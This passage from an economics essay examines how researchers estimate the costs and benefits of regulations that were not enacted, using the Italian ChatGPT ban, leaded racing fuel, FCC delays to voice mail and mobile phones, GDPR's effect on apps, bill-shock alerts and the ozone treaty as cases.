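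Bonabi and colleagues also conclude that access to ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6 percent. But this figure compares the weeks before and after the ban, and Italians had access in both periods. Knowledge sharing did not change detectably during the ban, so something other than access probably explains much of the later rise.

### Ways round the ban

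Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and Google searches for VPNs jumped within days. Bonabi and colleagues reason that their estimate is therefore too low, because some of the people they count as cut off still had access. But Kreitmeir and Raschky had suggested in their first paper that setting up a workaround takes time away from programming. If so, part of any fall in programming in the first few days came from the effort of evading the ban rather than from losing ChatGPT.

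Programmers could also switch tools. GitHub Copilot stayed available, though at that time it only completed blocks of code. Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it did not. Output fell by 5.2 percent where Copilot fully supported the language and by 8.5 percent where it did not. They call these results similar and see no sign of widespread switching. But switching would produce a gap in this direction, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule switching out.

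The sources disagree about whether rival chatbots were available in Italy. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe yet, and both they and Bertomeu and colleagues date Bard's arrival to July 2023. If so, using either one from Italy would also have required a workaround.

### Nine percent of a company's value

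Bertomeu and colleagues classed a firm as exposed if it belonged to an industry whose tasks ChatGPT could often do or speed up, mainly information and professional services. When they instead measured exposure by investors' interest in AI or by mentions of AI in company calls, they found falls of 6.8 to 9.2 percent.

Work lost during a month without a chatbot could hardly have reduced these firms' value by 9 percent. If investors value a company at 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would reduce that value by about 0.6 percent. Either investors expected lasting restrictions or something else hurt these firms at the same time. Their shares did not recover in the two months after the ban ended. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest the ban had damaged confidence, but an unrelated decline would produce the same pattern. The regression also gives large companies more weight, so bad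 news about one or two of them could have changed the result.

This is also not an estimate of the loss to Italy, because the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. The ban may have shifted value from some firms to others. The abstract of the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), does not mention the 9 percent result. It focuses on financial analysts and reports that those in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This comparison is more convincing because news about a company reaches both groups.

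### From one month in 2023 to a lasting rule

In *A cautionary tale*, a university news article (Savat, 2023), Bertomeu calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before regulators act and presents the ban as a warning about regulating AI. The studies cover only one side of such an analysis, because none of them puts a value on the privacy that the ban protected or on the age checks and the right to object that outlasted it.

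A lasting rule could also have very different costs. When the ban began, ChatGPT had been public for four months and GPT-4, its most capable model, for about two weeks. Few companies had reorganised their work around either. SUERF's *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, on Italian firms, reports that 54 percent of firms now say they use AI mainly to improve production and support processes. Removing a tool built into such a process would disrupt work more than removing a website that some employees consulted. Today's systems can also carry out whole programming tasks, so a finding that beginners did better without the error-prone chatbot of 2023 has little bearing on them.

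A permanent rule would give people time to adapt, which would reduce some harms and increase others. Companies could adopt permitted tools or retrain their staff, but they could also move abroad. Programmers might learn fewer new skills each year, and that loss would accumulate. Most rules are also narrower than a ban. For example, a requirement to test a model before release would delay new tools but leave people with the ones they already have.

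### Leaded fuel at the racetrack

The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, seven decades after companies began selling it, but exempted car racing and aviation. *The social cost of leaded gasoline* (Hollingsworth and Rudik, 2019) used the racing exemption to estimate how many people the remaining lead was killing. In 2007 two large organisers of stock car races, NASCAR and ARCA, switched their main series to unleaded fuel but kept holding races at the same tracks at about the same times of year.

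The removal of lead from racing fuel in 2007 is a cleaner test than its earlier removal from road fuel. From 1975, new American cars had catalytic converters. Lead damages these, so the cars needed unleaded fuel, and lead emissions fell together with the other pollutants that converters remove. Race cars have no converters, and lead was the only relevant ingredient of their fuel that changed in 2007.

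Hollingsworth and Rudik followed the lead from the air into people's blood and then to death records:

- Air monitors within 50 miles of a track recorded 14 percent more lead for every 100,000 miles of racing on leaded fuel in the previous week. Unleaded races had no effect.
- In the last two years before the switch, the share of tested children with high blood lead was 17 percent higher in counties with races than it would have been with unleaded fuel. In neighbouring counties it was 6 percent higher.
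- After the switch, deaths among people aged 65 and over fell by 1.7 percent in counties with races and 0.8 percent in neighbouring ones, relative to counties further away.

Applied to the years 1999 to 2006, the last result implies 32,000 premature deaths, or about 4,000 a year. This is an estimate of the deaths that a law ending the exemption in 1999 would have prevented, but no such law was enacted. Leaded racing fuel is still legal, and the organisers switched voluntarily after years of pressure from EPA. The American Economic Association's *Removing lead from auto racing* (2021) incorrectly states that the fuel stayed legal until 2007.

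Hollingsworth and Rudik valued each death at about $550,000, or roughly four years of life at $140,000 a year. The deaths therefore represent $2.2 billion in harm a year. Races emitted about 2 million grams of lead annually, so each gram did about $1,100 of damage through deaths alone. The published version, *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* (Hollingsworth and Rudik, 2021), reports the same figure.

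Several checks support the link to lead. IndyCar races, which use many of the same tracks but no leaded fuel, did not raise lead in the air, and neither did baseball games. Deaths from diabetes, which lead from races should not affect, did not fall after the switch. The evidence is weakest on the step from lead in blood to deaths. All the tracks switched at nearly the same time, just before a severe recession, so anything else that improved old people's health near racetracks after 2007 would be counted as an effect of the fuel. Hollingsworth and Rudik reply that the gap persisted after the economy recovered. This makes the recession an unlikely cause, but other slow changes remain possible.

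The effect is also surprisingly large. According to the paper, preventing as many deaths by reducing fine-particle pollution would have required removing about 80 percent of it around the tracks.

### Checks to run

Placebo tests can check whether a ban's apparent effect is due to its timing. Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis as if Italy's ChatGPT ban had started a week earlier, and then as if it had started in the week before Easter 2022, in case Italian programmers always behave differently before the holiday. Neither test reproduced their results.

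Researchers can check for anticipation by finding out when people first learned of the change and whether anyone acted early. NASCAR and ARCA tested unleaded fuel in 2006, and 14 percent of that year's race miles were already unleaded, so treating 2006 as a fully leaded year makes the estimated effect of the switch slightly too small. Anticipation can also affect the comparison group. France, Spain and Germany opened investigations of ChatGPT in April 2023, so investors may have started to fear bans there too. Bertomeu and colleagues repeated their analysis using only British firms for comparison and got similar share-price results.

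Workarounds matter most when the analyst wants to estimate the effect on people who actually lost the product. Suppose a quarter of Italian programmers used ChatGPT and nobody else's output changed. A 6.4 percent average fall in output across all programmers would then mean a fall of about 26 percent among users. If half of those users evaded the ban and lost no output, the fall among the rest would be about 51 percent. The analyst also has to consider whether the same workarounds would exist under the rule that was never enacted.

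Short-run effects can overstate or understate long-run ones. People can find substitutes for a banned chatbot over time, so a short ban may exaggerate the yearly cost of a long one. But lead stays in bones for decades, so the first years after a switch to unleaded fuel may show only part of the benefit.

Spillovers can also make the effect of a local rule a poor guide to the effect of a broader one. For example, if Italian firms lost contracts to French firms because of the ban, they might have kept those contracts under a ban covering all of Europe.

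The difficulty with lead is that a gram may do much more harm in some places than in others. Races produced about half a percent of the country's lead emissions. If all lead were as deadly per gram as the estimate for races implies, it would kill about 800,000 Americans a year, roughly a third of all deaths. Either most lead does far less harm per gram than lead from races, or the estimate for races is too high.

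The same problem arises with small aircraft, which still burn over 500,000 gallons of leaded fuel a day. *The social cost of leaded gasoline* (Hollingsworth and Rudik, 2020), a summary for general readers, calculates that even if aviation lead did only 1 percent as much damage per gram, the fuel's price would have to triple to cover the damage. But the 1 percent is an assumption, and estimating the real figure would require data on people who live near airports and under flight paths.

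## Valuing products that regulation delayed or prevented

When a regulator keeps a product off the market from the start, economists estimate its value to buyers from what people pay once the product, or something like it, goes on sale. They have no earlier sales to study, whereas Italians had used ChatGPT for months before they lost it, so researchers could compare their work with and without it. Counting the missing products, as studies of the drug lag did, doesn't measure their value to buyers.

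### The virtual price

The economist John Hicks suggested a way to do this in 1940, in work on measuring living standards under rationing. If a product's price is high enough, nobody will buy it. The lowest such price is its *virtual price*. For consumers, keeping a product off the market is equivalent to selling it at its virtual price, because they buy none of it either way. Economists can therefore value its absence with the methods they already use to value a change in price.

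*Consumer surplus* is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $12 a month for a service that costs $8 gains $4. The total gain is the area under the demand curve between the market price and the virtual price. If demand is a straight line, that area is a triangle:

consumer surplus = ½ × (virtual price − market price) × quantity sold

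In *New Products and Price Indices*, the MIT economist Jerry Hausman estimated that the virtual price of Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal launched in 1989, was about twice its actual price. The virtual price is the lowest price at which nobody would buy the product. If the demand curve were a straight line, a box costing $3 would have given its average buyer a surplus of $1.50.

### Ten years without voice mail

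In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Hausman (1997) used this method to estimate how much regulatory delay had cost American telephone customers. In the late 1970s AT&T proposed to offer voice mail through its local exchanges. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused in 1981 to let the company combine voice mail with ordinary telephone service, because it feared that AT&T would use telephone charges to subsidize voice mail. The court judgment that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering voice mail until 1988. They launched it in 1990 and had about 16 million subscribers by 1996.

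Hausman estimated demand using prices and subscriptions in 18 states from 1991 to 1994. A simple regression gave a *price elasticity* of −0.82, implying that subscriptions fall by 0.82 percent when the price rises by 1 percent. But companies may charge more where demand is strong, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Hausman therefore used prices in other states to isolate the part of each state's price that reflected the national cost of the technology. This gave an elasticity of −1.61, with a standard error of 0.52.

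He assumed that the elasticity is the same at every price. If e is its size without the minus sign, demand is A × p⁻ᵉ, where A is a constant, and the area above the market price p₁ is

∫ A p⁻ᵉ dp from p₁ to ∞ = p₁x₁ / (e − 1)

where x₁ is the quantity sold at p₁. Consumer surplus is therefore total spending divided by e − 1. This ignores the fact that paying more for one thing leaves people with less to spend on everything else. Hausman's full calculation allows for that, but it makes little difference here.

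Hausman estimated that voice mail was worth $1.27 billion a year to consumers by 1994. Under his formula, that value implies spending of about $0.77 billion. The table shows the value if the elasticity is one standard error lower or higher, and compares his demand curve with a straight line through the same point.

| Size of elasticity | Value with constant elasticity | Value with a straight line |
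|---|---|---|
| **1.084** | $9.2 billion | $0.36 billion |
| **1.607 (estimate)** | $1.27 billion | $0.24 billion |
| **2.130** | $0.68 billion | $0.18 billion |

An elasticity of 1, only 1.2 standard errors below the estimate, would make the value infinite. Hausman reports a standard error of $0.61 billion for the value itself, which suggests a much narrower range. But that range is symmetric, and the table shows that errors in the two directions are not equally large.

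The shape of the curve matters so much because most of the estimated value comes from the part where there are no data. Prices in Hausman's sample ran from $2.80 to $11 a month. At the average price of $8, about 82 percent of the estimated value comes from the part of the curve above $11.

Hausman offers the straight-line demand curve as a lower bound, with a virtual price of $13 a month and a value of $480 million a year. That value is twice the one in the table because it corresponds to 16 million subscribers, the number for 1996, who would have spent about $1.5 billion. For the same spending, his constant-elasticity formula would give a value of about $2.5 billion. His low and central estimates therefore seem to describe markets of different sizes, so comparing them understates the gap between the two methods.

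### What the discussants disputed

The economist Ariel Pakes, whose comment appears with the paper, doubted the demand model but accepted the lower bound. He argued that elasticity cannot be constant at every price and income. The model also left out the price of answering machines, the main alternative, and relied on time trends to capture its effect. Prices in other states might reflect a nationwide change in demand rather than costs. But he found it hard to believe that the keenest customer would refuse to pay $5 more than the going price. He thought an estimated loss of about $1 billion a year was, if anything, too low, partly because a phone company selling voice mail would have had a reason to cut the price of calls.

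The FCC had never compared this loss with the harm it feared. Hausman put the economic loss from a possible subsidy at less than $100,000. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, replied that this figure measures only lost efficiency, and that telephone customers might still have transferred a lot of money to the companies. He also suggested that the FCC might have withheld permission to make the companies open their networks to competitors. If so, the delay may have had a benefit that nobody has estimated.

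The length of the delay is also uncertain. Hausman puts the delay at about ten years in one place, but elsewhere says the service arrived five to seven years later than it would have without the FCC and the courts. At $1 billion a year, the difference between these estimates is worth $3 billion to $5 billion.

### Was the mobile phone ready in 1973?

Hausman's estimate for mobile phones is far larger, with a total cost to consumers of close to $100 billion. He writes that the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in late 1983 because the FCC could not decide who should provide it. He blames the FCC for seven to ten years of delay.

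The estimated elasticity here was −0.51, so the constant-elasticity formula gives no finite answer. Hausman instead measured the area under the demand curve between current prices and those of 1985, and got $49.8 billion a year, with a standard error of $22.6 billion. A straight-line demand curve gave $24.2 billion.

He then raised the lower figure to $31.2 billion, arguing that a virtual price of $97 a month was too low when some customers were already paying $125. But he seems to have confused the virtual price with its distance from the market price. With 42 million subscribers paying an average of $48.84 a month, a triangle worth $24.2 billion has to reach about $96 above the market price, which makes the virtual price about $145. That is already more than $125, so those customers' bills are no reason to raise the estimate.

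Hausman valued the delay by estimating what Americans would have gained in 1983 if mobile phones had already been on sale for a decade. He assumed an inflation-adjusted price 50 percent higher than in 1994 and estimated a loss of $33.5 billion for 1983, or $16.7 billion if demand had also been half as strong.

Rosston thought 50 percent was far too low. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, as in Hausman's price data, the 1983 handset cost $72 a month, more than the average subscriber's whole bill in 1996. Handsets would presumably have cost even more in 1973. Rosston added that the FCC's 1974 and 1975 plans would have given the airwaves to a single operator. Without the delay, Americans might have had mobile phones sooner, but from a monopoly.

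Launch dates in other countries are a check on the date. Japan's first commercial service opened in 1979 and the Nordic countries' in 1981. If the United States would otherwise have launched when they did, the delay was two to four years. A ten-year estimate assumes that American companies would have launched about six years before anyone else.

### Apps that nobody made

Hausman could value voice mail and mobile phones because both eventually went on sale. An analyst can't do the same for a product that was never made because a rule discouraged it. The analyst also can't simply ask which missing products would have succeeded, since even the companies that would have made them may not know. Around the time of its break-up, AT&T predicted about 1 million mobile phone subscribers by 1999, but the United States had 42 million by 1996.

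Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tried to estimate the value of apps that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had prevented. The law, which took effect on May 25, 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to let people see and delete the data held about them. The study followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

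The number of available apps fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to 1.9 million a year later. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, and together they had only about 3 percent of the market. The number of new apps launched each quarter fell by 47 percent, which matters more for consumers.

Suppose that 100 apps launch each month and 10 become popular. If developers could tell in advance which 10, a costly new rule would lead them to abandon some of the other 90, and consumers would lose little. If nobody could tell, halving the number of launches would also halve the number of popular apps. To test which case is closer to the truth, Janßen and colleagues compared the fall in launches with the fall in later use. Apps launched after GDPR attracted 45 percent less use, relative to the size of the market, than earlier apps had at the same age. This drop is almost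 as large as the fall in launches, which suggests that success was close to unpredictable.

They then used a structural model of consumers' choices to value the missing apps. It contains a number, σ, for how easily one app can replace another, from 0 (no more easily than doing without a new app) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.361. In a simplified version of the model, the value of a random selection of apps varies with their number raised to the power 1 − σ. If 52.8 percent remain, their value is

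0.528^(1 − 0.361) ≈ 0.66

of the original, a loss of 34 percent. The full model gives 32 percent. This loss would arise only in the long run, once apps launched at the lower rate had replaced all the older ones. Nobody observed it.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the paper's own checks show:

| Assumption | Loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| **Main estimate: 47 percent fewer apps, removed at random** | 32% |
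| **A third fewer apps** | About 20% |
| **Success slightly predictable** | 17.5% |
| **Apps much closer substitutes (σ = 0.75)** | About 13% |

"Slightly predictable" means a correlation of 0.12 between an app's expected and actual quality. Janßen and colleagues chose that value because the number of apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, somewhat less than the number of launches did. Their data therefore provide some support for a loss about half the headline figure.

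### Did the law do it?

GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, so there was no unaffected group of apps for comparison. In the year after it took effect, 42 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent of those by developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Either the law affected developers worldwide or apps were disappearing for another reason.

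Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google was removing apps from its store. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it began removing old ones the next year. On March 29, 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable fall in its total.

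Google's clean-up explains much of the exit, but it explains less of the fall in launches. Janßen and colleagues found that launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which the clean-up could not have affected. GDPR may still not have caused the whole decline, since developers for both stores may have been running out of easy ideas for apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, but it shows that the law prevented some launches.

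Later evidence also mostly suggests that GDPR had costs, though the effects are smaller. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, reviewed the research and accepted the Oxford objections to the apps study. They had expected modest effects at most, but concluded that the law is having a significant negative effect on innovation. Among German companies, sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9 percent, while sales of products new only to the company rose by 1.8 percent. The number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by about 22 to 25 percent relative to the United States, but this gap overstates the total loss of investment if investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones.

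*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites. Their weekly visits were down 4.9 percent after three months and 10 percent after eighteen, though nearly a quarter of the sites gained visits. Part of the measured decline may not be real. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that visitors who refuse tracking can drop out of the data even though they still use the site.

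### The missing value of privacy

None of these figures includes what people gained from better protection of their data, which was the purpose of the law. Janßen and colleagues tried to estimate this benefit from users' choices, but users seemed to prefer apps that asked for more sensitive permissions, probably because such apps do more. A map app, for example, is more useful when it can access the user's location.

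Janßen and colleagues roughly compared the privacy gain with the loss from missing apps, using other studies that valued each sensitive permission avoided at $0.25 to $2.50 a year. The average app asked for 0.1 fewer permissions after GDPR, and people use about 45 apps, so the gain is between $1.13 and $11.25 per person. The estimated loss is $28.74, based on a 32 percent fall in consumer surplus. With a fall of 17.5 percent it would be about $16, and with 13 percent about $12, close to the top of the range for the privacy gain. Janßen and colleagues also have little confidence in their dollar values, because they had no good way to isolate the effect of price on demand.

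GDPR also has benefits unrelated to permissions. CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (2025) estimates that the duty to tell people about data breaches has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion in losses from identity theft across the EU. CNIL, the French data protection authority, enforces the law and so has an interest in the result. The estimate relies on earlier studies in which breach notices reduced identity theft by 2.5 or 6.1 percent. It leaves out other cybercrime and the law's security requirements, so comparing it with the apps figure can't show whether GDPR was worthwhile.

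### A country that never passed the rule

If a country never banned a product, an analyst can estimate what a ban would cost consumers there from local prices and sales. Suppose they spend $1 billion a year on the product and the price elasticity of demand is −2. A ban would cost them $1 billion a year if the elasticity is constant, and $250 million if the demand curve is a straight line. An analyst should report both figures, since sales at ordinary prices rarely show which shape is right. If the product is not yet on sale anywhere, an analyst can sometimes value it by estimating what people pay for its features in existing products, as Pakes notes.

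To estimate how many new products a rule would have discouraged, an analyst has to use the fall in launches in places that adopted it. GDPR is difficult to use this way because its effects crossed borders. Janßen and colleagues checked that apps which vanished from the Play Store in Germany had also vanished from its versions for non-EU countries, which had not passed the law.

The 32 percent figure therefore compares a world with GDPR to a world without it. Another country that passed a similar law would probably lose less, since developers who sell in Europe already comply with GDPR. To estimate what a country saves by not having such a law, an analyst should count only the apps that developers would withdraw or never launch there if the law passed.

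## Simulating a rule with a model of a market or of nature

When no country has adopted a rule, an analyst has to simulate its effects. An economist fits a structural model to data from a market without the rule, then adds the rule to the model and recalculates what everyone would do. The study of apps lost to GDPR used a model of consumers' choices in this way. A full simulation also calculates how firms would change their prices, and those changes can turn a predicted gain into a loss.

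### Warning customers about their phone bills

In the early 2000s a typical American mobile plan had a fixed monthly fee, an allowance of free minutes and a steep overage price for each minute beyond the allowance. Customers who lost count could get "bill shock", a much larger bill than they expected. The FCC proposed making carriers warn customers who had used up their allowance. The carriers' trade group objected that this would violate the carriers' freedom of speech, but in October 2011 it announced that carriers would voluntarily send alerts by April 2013, and this agreement took the place of the rule.

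If every carrier keeps to the agreement to send alerts, consumers have lost almost nothing by not having the rule, because the baseline already includes alerts. Economists have instead studied what alerts would have done in the earlier market, which had none. *Cellular Service Demand* (Grubb and Osborne, 2015) predicted that alerts in 2002–2004 would have cost the average consumer $33 a year. *An Empirical Model of the Effects of “Bill Shock” Regulation* (Chen, Jiang and Syed Shah, 2022) predicted that consumers would have gained a total of $132 million a month.

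The second figure covers 26 markets with about 80 million households, so it comes to roughly $20 per household a year. Because each market is one region in one year, the total may count some households twice, which makes the per-household figure safer to use.

### Building the model

Chen and colleagues divide decisions in the market into three stages. Carriers set prices, households choose a plan or go without, and subscribers decide how long to talk. The calculation starts with the last stage and works back, because a household choosing a plan has to anticipate how much it will call, and a carrier setting prices has to anticipate both choices.

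Leaving aside the fixed fee, a subscriber who talks for q minutes in a month gets

θ ln(q) + (T − q) − a × p × max(q − A, 0)

where θ measures how much the subscriber likes calling, T is the time available, A is the allowance, p is the overage price and a is the importance of a dollar. While minutes are free, the subscriber keeps talking until another minute is worth no more than other uses of time, which happens at q = θ. Once the overage price applies, the stopping point is θ / (1 + ap). Someone who would talk for 400 minutes if calls were free, but has an allowance of 120 minutes and an overage price of 60 cents, would stop at exactly 120.

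That assumes the subscriber keeps an accurate count. In the model, someone who believes they have used x minutes has really used xω, where ω is a random error that averages 1. An alert reveals the error when the allowance runs out.

Chen and colleagues can't observe the counting error ω, so they infer its size from phone bills. If subscribers counted perfectly, the model predicts that about half would finish the month within 10 percent of their allowance. In the data, only 6 percent of high-income households and 8 percent of low-income ones did. The researchers choose the error that makes the model reproduce these shares. But people may also miss their allowance because they can't foresee how many calls they will need. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this would make their estimate of the error, and therefore of the benefit from alerts, too high.

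They also infer carriers' costs by assuming that carriers charged the most profitable prices. This gives average costs of 14 to 20 cents a minute for the four largest carriers. One of them, Sprint, reported 11 cents to the FCC in 2003.

### Fixed prices and new prices

The simulation first adds alerts while holding prices fixed, then lets each carrier change its prices until none could gain by changing them again.

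| Per month | No alerts | Alerts, old prices | Alerts, new prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Households with a mobile phone** | 41 million | 45 million | 49 million |
| **Total minutes of calls** | 4.4 billion | 5.6 billion | 4.3 billion |
| **Chance that a subscriber pays for overage** | 21% | 9% | 51% |
| **Consumer surplus** | $2,008 million | $2,061 million | $2,140 million |
| **Carriers' profit** | $248 million | $131 million | $423 million |
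| **Total surplus** | $2,256 million | $2,192 million | $2,563 million |

At the old prices, total surplus falls by $64 million. Many subscribers had been using much less than their allowance for fear of exceeding it. With alerts they can safely use all of it, but the extra calls are worth less to them than they cost the carriers. If a minute cost 11 cents, however, the 1.16 billion extra minutes would cost the carriers about $35 million to $104 million less than estimated, which could eliminate the loss.

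Once carriers can reprice, they cut the average fixed fee from $40 to $30, the allowance from 311 minutes to 147 and the overage price from 35 cents to 18. The lower fees attract 8 million more households than subscribed before the alerts. Total calling hardly changes, but it is spread over more households, and each household values its first minutes more than its last, so total surplus is $307 million higher than without alerts. About half of subscribers now knowingly pay for overage.

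The predicted 71 percent rise in profit is hard to reconcile with the carriers' behaviour. They could have introduced alerts without waiting for the FCC, and their trade group fought the proposal. A carrier that acted alone might have lost money even if all would have gained by acting together, but that doesn't explain why the trade group opposed a rule that would have bound them all.

### How alerts could make customers worse off

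Grubb and Osborne used the phone bills of students at one university who had plans with a single national carrier. In *Dynamic Nonlinear Pricing*, Grubb (2012) reports that the students called more after 9 p.m., when off-peak calling began, which shows that they paid attention to prices. But they did not cut back after a period of heavy use, which suggests that they weren't tracking their usage.

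Because the bills covered the same students for many months, Grubb and Osborne could also compare the plans students chose with the calls they later made. They concluded that students were *overconfident*, meaning they underestimated how far their future calling might differ from what they expected.

An example from Grubb shows how carriers could profit from this. Serving a customer costs $50 plus 5 cents a minute. Customers value each minute at 45 cents until they have had enough. That point is equally likely to be 100, 400 or 700 minutes, but all of them feel certain it will be 400. Carriers therefore offer 400 free minutes and charge 45 cents for each minute after that. The average customer pays $45 in overage fees, and competition forces carriers to return this money through a low fixed fee of $25. The average customer's surplus is $110.

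The example has no alerts, but they are easy to add. Suppose a warning makes the heaviest callers stop at 400 minutes. Carriers lose their overage revenue, average use falls from 400 minutes to 300, and carriers have to raise the fixed fee to $65 to cover their costs. Average surplus falls to $70. The average customer saves $45 in overage fees but pays $40 more in fixed fees and loses calls worth $45.

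Grubb and Osborne's simulation works in a similar way. Osborne says in *Cell phone 'bill shock' warnings can leave consumers worse off* (2015) that fixed fees go up, free minutes go down and some overage rates fall. If prices had not changed, each student would have saved about $103 a year, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM professor explores impact of cellphone bill-shock warnings*. That article subtracts the $33 from these savings, but in the study $33 is the net loss.

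The estimated loss changed a good deal as the work progressed. Grubb's preliminary figures were a gain of $21 a year at fixed prices and a loss of about $25 after repricing. Grubb and Osborne, in a 2012 draft of *Cellular Service Demand*, estimated a loss of $2. All three estimates after repricing are losses, but they range from $2 to $33 depending on the details of the model.

### Why the two predictions have opposite signs

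The result depends partly on what consumers believe. In the model by Chen and colleagues, consumers miscount their minutes but know how large their errors tend to be. They respond to a lower overage price by making more calls, so carriers can replace accidental overage with deliberate overage. Overconfident consumers respond less, because they don't expect to exceed their allowance.

Beliefs can explain only part of the difference between the two predictions, however. Grubb and Osborne found that alerts would have little or no effect without overconfidence, so removing it from their model would eliminate the loss but not produce the gain that Chen and colleagues predict. Much of that gain depends on new subscribers who join because fixed fees fall, whereas fixed fees rise in Grubb and Osborne's simulation.

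Data on students who already have phones reveal little about households that have none. Chen and colleagues had a national survey of more than 260,000 households, half of them without a mobile phone, but they estimated calling behaviour from only 1,987 bills. They had dropped 73 percent of the detailed bills because they could not match them to plans then on sale. This left mainly people who had recently joined or switched plans, so the sample may no longer represent the country.

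The data also allow only an imprecise estimate of how strongly households respond to price. The estimated price coefficient is −16.15, with a standard error of 16.84. The model uses this coefficient to predict how many households join when fees fall and to convert its units into dollars. A realistic margin of error for the $307 million gain would therefore be wide, but Chen and colleagues don't report one.

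Chen and colleagues tested whether mistaken beliefs would change the result. If people underestimate their usage by about 10 percent, the consumer gain rises to $207 million a month, and if they overestimate it by about as much, the gain falls to $79 million. Both tests concern errors about how much people have already used. The researchers did not test the bias of Grubb and Osborne's students, who were too certain about how much they would use in the future.

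Most people can also lose from a rule that produces an average gain. In an earlier version of the national study, Jiang (2014) found that the majority of consumers lost, but large gains for heavy users made the average positive. Someone who cares about the typical customer could therefore use the model to argue against alerts, even though it predicts an average gain.

Researchers can test some parts of such models with a trial. Boston College's *Banking on a timely warning* reports that in a 2017 field experiment at the six largest British retail banks, automatic text alerts reduced overdraft and unpaid-item charges by 4 to 19 percent. The experiment measures how customers respond to a warning, but it can't show how the banks would set their other fees if every customer received one.

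### The ozone layer without a treaty

Physical scientists simulate missing policies in much the same way. Their models have the advantage of not being subject to the Lucas critique, because molecules react the same way whatever a government decides.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs and similar chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Because the rule was enacted, researchers cannot observe the world without it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated that world with a model of the atmosphere's chemistry, temperature and winds, assuming that production of these chemicals grew by 3 percent a year from 1974.

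By 2020, the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone relative to 1980. Shortly before 2040, the loss reached about 29 percent, and the global average fell below 220 Dobson units, the level scientists use to mark the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole. By 2065, the loss was 67 percent. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone declined slowly until the early 2050s and then collapsed within six years, because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the hole over Antarctica.

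In the simulation, the noon UV index in midsummer in the northern mid-latitudes reached nearly 15 by 2040 and more than 30 by 2065, when light skin would burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15. DNA-damaging ultraviolet light increased by about 550 percent between 1980 and 2065. These figures describe outdoor exposure. The number of extra skin cancers would also depend on how much people changed their habits.

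The physical part of the simulation is credible because the model reproduces past observations well, and a simpler model with different chemistry and a different treatment of winds gave similar losses after 2000. The simulation does have known gaps. For example, it omits the extra surface warming that the chemicals would have caused as greenhouse gases.

### Was 3 percent growth plausible?

The growth rate is a much weaker part of the estimate because it depends on what people do. By 2065, production would be almost 15 times its 1974 level if it grew 3 percent a year, but only about 2.5 times if it grew 1 percent a year.

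Growth of 3 percent a year is a cautious assumption by past standards. CFC production grew by 12 to 17 percent a year up to 1974, and a 1996 simulation by Michael Prather and colleagues used growth of about 5 to 7 percent. But Newman and colleagues also assume that nobody gave an early warning about CFCs, so their simulated world lacks both the 1974 discovery and the treaty, and nobody in it reacts as the ozone disappears.

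In reality, several groups could have reduced CFC use without a treaty. Consumers could have avoided aerosol sprays, and governments could have acted alone, as the United States did when it banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and a growing hole would have increased pressure for more bans. Companies could have switched to other chemicals. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, note that du Pont owned patents on promising substitutes and may have seen the end of CFCs as a chance to gain market share.

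These reactions would probably have achieved much less than the treaty did. A country that cut production on its own would have paid the full cost and received only part of the benefit, and du Pont's patents were worth more if its rivals also had to stop selling CFCs. Still, it's hard to believe that production would have kept growing at the same rate for decades while people were getting sunburned in 5 minutes. The 17 percent loss by 2020 is therefore a more credible estimate of what the treaty prevented than the 67 percent loss by 2065, though even the 2020 figure leaves out responses that had already begun.

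A reader who rejects the simulation's growth rate can still use its results. Ozone falls roughly in proportion to the rise in chlorine and bromine, so the reader can look up the loss for a given concentration and ignore the date. If separate national bans had eventually held the concentration at its simulated 2020 level, the loss would have stayed near 17 percent. That level is about three times what scientists projected for 2020 under the treaty.

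### How cost forecasts compare with later measurements

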